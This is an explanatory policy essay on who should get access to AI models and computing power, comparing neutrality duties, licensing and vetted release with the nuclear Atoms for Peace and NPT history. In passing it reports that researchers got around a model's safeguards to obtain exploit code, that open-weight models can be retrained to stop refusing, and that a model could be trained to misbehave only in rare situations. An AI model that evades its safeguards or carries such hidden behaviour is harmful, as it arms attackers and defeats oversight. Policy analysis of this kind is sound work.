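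The Digital Markets Act will stop Amazon and Microsoft from using their business customers' private data to compete with those customers, and will strengthen customers' rights to take their data elsewhere. But its duty to offer fair terms of access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so it doesn't clearly require a cloud company to accept every customer or to share scarce chips fairly. The law also has no category for AI models. In 2025 the Commission opened a separate inquiry into whether the law's duties suit cloud computing, which could lead to changes.

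### The Google search order

American law has no general rule requiring cloud and AI companies to serve everyone on equal terms. The closest precedent is the government's case against Google's search monopoly. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and some data on how people use its results with "qualified competitors", which can include AI companies. Google must also sell them search results to show their own users. The judge did not make Google sell its Chrome browser.

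A search engine with more users learns more about which results people want, improves, and attracts still more users. Mehta's order is meant to break this cycle by giving rivals some of what Google learned while it was breaking the law, but it leaves out data on advertisements.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to delay the data sharing, arguing that the sharing would endanger users' privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. The Justice Department then filed its own appeal.

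The Google case is a poor model for AI regulation. The government sued in October 2020 and waited almost five years for an order. It also had to prove that Google had broken antitrust law, and a developer can lead the AI market without doing anything illegal. Ramzanali and Rajan therefore prefer a new statute to antitrust suits. The FTC could try to write the rule itself, but they expect a court challenge, and recent net neutrality rulings show how easily an agency can lose one.

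### Forced licensing of model weights

A government could instead order developers to license their models' parameters, usually called weights. When Bell had to license its patents in the 1950s, other companies built on its inventions more. The comparison is weak, because patents don't keep most companies out of frontier AI.

To get a patent, an inventor must publish the invention. Google has held an American patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, since 2019, yet many companies build transformers without its permission. A compulsory patent licence would not give these companies the thousands of chips they need, or the things other developers keep secret, such as the weights, the mix of training data, and the experience of getting a huge training run to work.

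A licence to the weights would provide one of these things. The licensee could run the model on rented machines, adapt it, and keep using it even if the developer cut off everyone else. But the licensee wouldn't learn from the weights how to train the next model. American chemical firms likewise found that confiscated German patents didn't give them all the knowledge they needed.

The fee would also be hard to set. A low fee would remove much of the reason to spend heavily on training, while a high one would exclude the small firms the policy is supposed to help. In the United States, the developer could demand compensation, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property that the government may not take without paying. If a dispute lasted two years, few people would still want the model by the time it was licensed.

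The Bell decree also let the company charge for its future inventions, which a standing rule on weights would not. If developers knew they would have to license every new model, they would have more reason to spend less on training or to keep their best models for their own use.

In 2025 Shriyash Upadhyay and colleagues proposed a milder rule that would require large labs to release small "analog" models, trained in a similar way to their biggest private models and distilled from them. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one's answers. Outside researchers could then look for flaws and test safety methods on the small models without the labs having to disclose the large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that this would cost little because the labs could reuse their data and equipment, and that methods developed on small models often work on large ones.

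Analog models would help researchers more than businesses, which mostly want the strongest model they can afford. Their value for safety depends on how closely they resemble the large models. If a dangerous ability or behavior appears only at large scale, testing a small copy could give false reassurance. Competitors would also study the copies to learn something about the labs' methods.

### A personal right to AI

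These duties all protect businesses that buy computing power or models. Some people argue that each person should also have a right to use AI. Altman wrote in September 2025 that access to AI may eventually be something "we consider a fundamental human right". The argument is strongest if people without AI end up at a serious disadvantage in school, at work or in court. Societies already treat schooling as a right, and many give poor defendants a lawyer.

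Two recent versions of a right to computing or AI would not oblige anyone to provide a service. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, limits the state's power to restrict people's lawful use of computers. It protects people who already have computing power but does not help others get it. *The Right to AI*, a 2025 paper by Rashid Mushkani and colleagues, argues for a right to take part in decisions about how AI is built and governed.

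Under a right to be served, someone would have to pay for the service and someone would have to decide how good it must be. Universal telephone service had a clear standard, which was a working line at an affordable price. A "basic" AI model from 2024 would be a poor substitute for a current one, so the standard would have to keep rising, and the cost of meeting it might rise too. As with electricity in rural Kenya, providing the service would not guarantee that people benefited from it.

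A narrower right would burden companies less. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that a city-owned utility must give customers notice and a chance to dispute the bill before cutting them off. Private AI companies have no such constitutional duty, but a law could give their customers notice, reasons and an appeal. This would help people who lose an account by mistake, and would have given Windsurf more time.

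### Competition, prices and investment

The case against regulating AI models starts with competition. Four large American developers sell access to models, others give theirs away, and the leading developer has changed within two years. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has a monopolist's power for a few months after a major release. They think these short leads could still put start-ups out of business, or become permanent if models learn to improve themselves. A permanent lead is speculative, and the risk to start-ups matters only if customers can't switch quickly. Most coding tools already offer several developers' models.

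Narechania and Sitaraman don't think open-weight models solve the problem. Companies still run them on the same few clouds, and large firms can profit from free software that others build. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a competing service based on the open-source database MongoDB. This is a good argument for regulating the cloud but a weaker one for regulating models, because a company that holds a copy of the weights can move to another cloud, and the model's developer can't cut it off.

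Falling prices make price caps less useful. A cap based on last year's costs does nothing if the market price has since halved, and sellers may even treat it as a target. An equal-treatment rule avoids this problem because the regulator compares what two customers pay and does not have to know the right price.

Rules can also go out of date. *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), by someone who works in AI infrastructure, argues that policy papers often describe the industry as it was six months earlier. For example, *AI Neutrality*, published in January 2026, illustrates favouritism with the claim that Claude was not built into Microsoft's cloud, but Microsoft had begun offering Claude there two months before.

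Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's basic structure changes slowly even when its products change quickly. That seems right for the cloud, where the same three companies have led for years. The argument is less convincing for models, although a simple rule against discrimination could survive many product changes. The American attempt to make telephone companies rent out their networks went wrong partly because regulators had to keep revising what the companies must share and at what price.

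The effect on investment depends on the rule. Equal treatment should discourage investment least, because companies could still set high prices as long as they offered everyone the same ones. Price limits would reduce the return on building data centres, and European evidence suggests that network owners invest less when they must share their networks. Separation would cut off a major source of money for independent AI developers, in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars.

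Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the current market discourages investment too, because venture capitalists avoid businesses that a dominant platform could crush. They also say that rules against discrimination helped internet companies grow. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has compared their size for AI.

### Refusing dangerous customers

A duty to serve everyone conflicts with a duty to stop misuse. Utilities have long been able to refuse some customers, as when a railway turned away dangerous cargo. AI developers would find it harder to decide whom to refuse, because they often have to guess what a customer intends, whereas a railway could usually tell what was in the wagon.

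Every user depends on the same few clouds and models, and Narechania and Sitaraman see this as an opportunity to have providers screen customers. They say that making providers liable for harm done with their services would push providers to do this, but admit that it could also make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Ramzanali's proposal for the cloud likewise combines neutrality with a duty to check customers' identities.

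The *AI Neutrality* bill handles this conflict badly. Ramzanali and Rajan want developers to be free to refuse service to prevent fraud and security risks, but the draft exception provides only that nothing in the law shall "require" a company to protect against malicious activity. Read literally, that does not permit a company to refuse a suspicious customer. The wording would be easy to fix, but the mistake could matter a great deal in court.

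Deciding who judges the risk is more difficult. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying that Parler could not effectively remove posts that encouraged violence. Nie and colleagues object to private companies making such decisions alone. Under a duty to serve, Amazon would have had to point to a published rule, apply it equally to other customers, and defend its decision to a regulator.

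That procedure would work less well when only the developer understands the danger. Suppose a developer sells a security product that uses its model to search software for flaws, but refuses to give an independent security firm the same function, saying criminals might get hold of it. The refusal could be a sensible precaution or a way to keep a profitable market, and a regulator would need its own technical experts to tell which.

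## What if wider access also spreads the danger?

The same equipment can make fuel for a power station or explosive for a bomb, so governments that shared nuclear technology after 1953 had to contain it while spreading it. They asked recipients to promise not to build weapons and, later, to let inspectors in. India still used a reactor supplied by Canada to make its first nuclear explosive, and scholars disagree about how often civilian help led to weapons. In 2026 the American government began limiting who could use the most capable AI models out of a similar worry, but it has not published the rules.

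### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 secrecy had failed to stop the atomic bomb from spreading, as the Soviet Union had tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952. On December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other bomb material to a new international agency, which would share it out for medicine, farming and electricity.

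The shared stockpile achieved little. Instead, Congress changed the law in 1954 so that Americans could help other countries directly, under an agreement with each government, and other suppliers made similar agreements. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) counted more than 2,000 such agreements between 1950 and 2000. Some provided only training for scientists, while others provided power stations or research reactors, which are small reactors for experiments and for making medical materials.

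Countries that supplied nuclear technology had strategic motives as well as generous ones. In a separate study, Fuhrmann found that suppliers mainly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favoured other democracies. American officials also expected to gain influence. A 1957 government report, quoted in Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), predicted that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept checks on the technology.

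The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that countries did not use it for military purposes. Under these checks, called safeguards, a government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count fuel, take samples, compare the results with the records, and leave seals and cameras in place. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

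Safeguards work well at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in large pieces that inspectors can count. They work less well at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Suppliers therefore worry most about reprocessing plants and about enrichment plants, which concentrate uranium for reactor fuel or, with more processing, for weapons.

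### The bargain in Article IV

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned these arrangements into a general bargain. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, and they promised to negotiate disarmament. Every other member agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear work. In return, Article IV recognised each member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members to share it.

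Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, does not clearly exclude enrichment or reprocessing. A member can therefore legally build much of what a bomb requires while under inspection, then leave the treaty on three months' notice. Iran has used the article to defend its enrichment programme.

Inspectors also depended on governments to declare their sites. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. By then it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. American intelligence had spotted one of the reactors in 1982, two years after construction began.

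### Who gained

Thirty-one countries were generating nuclear power by 2017, according to Miller. Far more countries had access to nuclear technology than ever used it to generate electricity. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Chile, Thailand and Ireland, signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Austria, the Philippines, Poland and Cuba started building one but never ran it. Peru, Ghana and Jamaica have only research reactors.

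The countries that gained most were probably those with an electricity grid and an industrial base large enough to use a power station. Nobody has compared the value of this help with its cost, as economists have for rural electricity. Many countries would have bought reactors commercially without a programme to promote them, so it is hard to isolate what Atoms for Peace added.

### India's reactor

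Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, which started up in 1960. The United States provided the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither arranged for inspections.

The reactor produced plutonium, and India extracted it in its own plant, using a chemical process the United States had made public in the 1950s. On May 18, 1974, India set off a nuclear device made with this plutonium. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise.

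Canada broke off nuclear cooperation. The main supplier countries began meeting to agree on common export rules, and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1978 the United States would export nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear sites, including those built without American help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. So suppliers began requiring full inspection in return for help about 25 to 40 years after the sharing began.

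### Does civilian help lead to bombs?

Fuhrmann tested whether India was an exception by comparing countries with and without civilian nuclear agreements over half a century. Countries that received help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. This was true even for help such as training scientists and providing research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

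The pattern may have other causes. Suppliers tend to help the enemies of their enemies, and a country with a dangerous enemy has more reason to want a bomb whether or not it gets help. A government that already wants a bomb may also sign civilian agreements to get the technology. Fuhrmann's statistics account for security threats, but a government's fear is hard to measure.

Four scholars replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal, and he answered them (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had found in other research that weapons programmes follow a narrower kind of help, namely enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs. France, for example, helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant from the late 1950s. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can share power stations fairly safely as long as they withhold those technologies and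 designs.

The most thorough challenge is Miller's article, which examines whether countries with power reactors were more likely to start a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000. The table gives the annual chance of starting a programme. The number of starts is calculated from Miller's percentages and the number of observations.

| Country's situation | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Starts |
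|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor running | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 0.20% | 11 |

Countries with a running reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a nuclear weapons programme. When reactors under construction are also counted, the risk looks more than twice as high for countries with one. Most of that gap disappears once Miller allows for wealth and industry, since countries that can build a power station can more easily build a bomb too. Countries with a reactor running or under construction then have about 40 percent higher odds of starting a programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Countries with an industrial base have about 600 percent higher odds.

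With only 15 starts in the data, Miller could easily have missed a moderate effect. But a very large effect would probably have shown up, and in seven of Miller's nine main estimates the link is negative. Reactors did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Among the countries that tried, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. This comparison is fragile, because counting North Korea as a country with a programme changes it to five of ten against two of seven.

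Miller thinks nuclear power stations make it easier for a country to build a bomb but harder to get away with it. They attract inspectors and foreign spies, and most of them run on imported fuel. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so a country that cheated could lose its fuel and the electricity it produced. In the 1970s the United States used this kind of leverage to block or restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Iraq after 1981, Israel and North Korea avoided using power stations to develop weapons and worked in secret.

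Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measure different things. Miller deliberately leaves out research reactors and training, and India's plutonium came from a research reactor. A country keeps what its scientists have learned but must go on buying fuel. Help that left the recipient dependent on the supplier seems to have been safer than help the supplier could not withdraw.

### Washington limits AI models

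In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Banks, hospitals and power grids run on software with undiscovered flaws, and finding one can help someone fix it or use it to break in. Anthropic restricted the model to a few companies, according to Neowin, a technology news site.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order sets up a voluntary process in which developers let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials were to design classified tests of hacking ability and use them to decide which models the process covers. The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

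One week later Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for everyone and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, to help them defend their systems. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export control law to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality when they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

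Anthropic describes the episode in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

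The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. His statement does not explain what the danger was. Anthropic's tests make the ban look disproportionate, but Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government has not published its own evidence.

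Two White House offices next asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got the model on June 26, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed in order to reach a general release sooner, and that the arrangement should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

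### A licence in all but name

In early August, officials reportedly finished the framework for reviewing new models, but they have not published it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, lists what outsiders don't know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether a participating developer may still share a model with other governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

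Conner calls this a licensing system in practice. No law made OpenAI delay GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a company that released a model officials disliked. Conner had made the case at more length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. There, Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries most that a president could secretly reward friends, for example by giving one party's campaign early access to a new model and denying it to the other's.

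That example is hypothetical, but the secrecy causes problems even if officials behave perfectly. A country that wanted a reactor in 1980 could find out the conditions it had to accept in return, but a start-up that trains a strong model in 2026 cannot look up whether it needs approval or how to get it. Tech Policy Press suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests themselves classified. This seems practical, since American chip export rules already use published performance measures.

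### Chips as the control point

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended controls to most of the world, with different limits for different groups of countries. The Trump administration dropped that plan and promised a replacement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, lists the options at the time, including a stricter worldwide licensing system or controls aimed at places where smuggling is common.

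Because these rules covered only where the chips went, a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in another country's data centre. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

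The rule treats computing power a little like reactor fuel, which a supplier can stop delivering. But data centre owners have to find out who their customers really are, and a Chinese company can rent through a firm registered elsewhere. The rule could also reduce access outside China, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and slowing them down slows the supply of free models to everyone.

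### Open-weight models

Open-weight release gives broad access without a mandate, since no regulator has to set a price or draw up a list of eligible users. Researchers use open-weight models to study their internals, and some businesses use them to keep data on their own computers.

The best open-weight models trail the best private ones by some months, a lag short enough for many firms to accept in return for low cost. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take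 years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

The developer of a Chinese model could train it to behave badly in rare situations, which is hard to detect by testing. This is more of a worry than data transfer, since running the model on an American server does not by itself send data to China. The chairs' second recommendation is probably the more useful one, since companies told to give up a cheap model will want another. Sudden restrictions on American models work against that recommendation, because a business that lost access to Fable for more than two weeks in June had good reason to prefer a model that nobody could switch off.

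The same permanence makes open release risky. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could shut the model down while it added a filter. If it had published the weights, thousands of people might already have had copies that a filter on Anthropic's servers would not affect. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests, usually for a small fraction of what the original training cost.

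Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points. Two plausible points are before a model is published and at the large data centres that run the biggest models, which most people cannot run at home. American law may limit even these controls. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

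### Would the capability spread anyway?

Limits on access may only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that cheap models will catch up with expensive ones because each extra dollar spent on training improves a model less than the one before.

They start from an established formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. If C is the number of operations used in training,

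loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of training removes. Gundlach and colleagues then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from better chips, which do 1.4 times as much per dollar each year, and from better training methods, which multiply the value of each operation by 2.8. Putting those numbers into the formula gives:

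| Years | Large developer's budget | Small model's loss above the floor | Large model's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap is widest after a little more than three years and then shrinks, even though the large developer eventually spends hundreds of thousands of times as much. Under an older version of the formula, it peaks after about ten years. People who only want to use a finished model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year, so users can soon run one as large as the best model available.

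The evidence is mixed on whether cheaper models are catching up with the best ones. On a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best model and the best cheap one has narrowed quickly. For models of a fixed small size, the gap looks constant or even growing.

The argument depends heavily on both developers having the same methods. In the formula, better methods matter more than better chips, and the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. If the small developer gets new methods two years late, the gap is wider throughout. The formula also describes models that learn to predict human writing. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from other models' output, and most leading developers now rely on both kinds of training.

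Small differences between models can also matter a lot in a contest or a long task. Suppose breaking into a network takes 50 steps, and one model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and another 95 percent. The weaker model succeeds about once in 200 attempts and the stronger about once in 13. Two models that look nearly equal on a short test could pose quite different risks.

If cheap models do catch up, restrictions create a delay that Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window". In that time, defenders could fix software and researchers could study the risks before everyone has the same abilities. But only a few companies and governments can use the powerful technology during the window.

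### Vetted users first

A developer can release a dangerous ability first to people who will use it for defence. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives software developers more help with security work if they verify their identity. In spring 2026, OpenAI also offered a special version of GPT-5.5 to people who protect critical infrastructure. Neowin says OpenAI's approach reached thousands of developers, and contrasts it with Anthropic's shorter access list.

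Early access works best for flaws that defenders can find and fix once. If a bank's engineers get a model three months before criminals get an equally good one, they can use that time to find and repair flaws in the bank's software. Early access helps less against threats that nobody can fix in advance, such as help with making a biological weapon. It also helps less for organisations that are slow to install repairs, which tend to be the ones nobody thinks to vet for early access, like a small hospital or a town's water company.

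Someone also has to choose who gets access first. A list of about 20 companies leaves out most of their competitors, which conflicts with the idea that a developer should serve all customers on equal terms. The conflict is mild if the others wait two weeks, as they did for GPT-5.6, but serious if they wait a year. Choosing companies through an open procedure with published criteria would help. Public computing programmes already review each applicant's project and could add a security check without much extra work.

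### Access without the weights

Most people use leading models as a hosted service, with the model kept on the developer's machines. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly add new safeguards. A hosted model resembles a power station that runs on imported fuel, because the customer gets the benefit but still depends on the supplier.

Dangerous requests are hard to tell from ordinary ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99 percent of these but also blocks 1 percent of innocent requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. Many of those blocked will be security professionals, whose work looks most like an attack. This is a good reason to combine filters with vetting, so that known defenders face fewer filters.

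Hosting also makes customers dependent on the company and on its government. Foreign users of Fable 5 lost access because of an American security decision they had no say in. Some countries will respond by building their own models or using Chinese ones.

### Help in return for inspection

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international version of the nuclear bargain. An International AI Agency would promote research, share benefits, and check that member countries properly regulate the training of the largest models. Under a separate agreement, only countries that passed its checks could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would make random visits to confirm that chips were where their owners said.

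AI chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips. Training a leading model also requires an enormous data centre, which is hard to hide.

But inspectors can't measure what a model can do the way they can weigh plutonium. Counting chips shows whether a country has the means to train a powerful model, but reveals little about whether it has done so safely. The IAEA's technical help is also an awkward precedent. Miller cites research by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, who found that countries receiving IAEA help with making nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue weapons. An AI agency would probably do better to share hosted models and their benefits, such as medical tools,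 than to teach countries how to train frontier models.

American policy has also moved away from Belfield's plan, which built on an order requiring companies to report their largest training runs. Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, and cooperation under the 2026 order is voluntary. The United States uses chip exports mainly to deny access to rivals, and has no standing offer of chips to countries that accept inspection.

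Governments would also have to act while advanced chips are still scarce. Countries had a reason to accept inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they could not easily get reactors and fuel elsewhere. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing power, or to spread training across many small sites.
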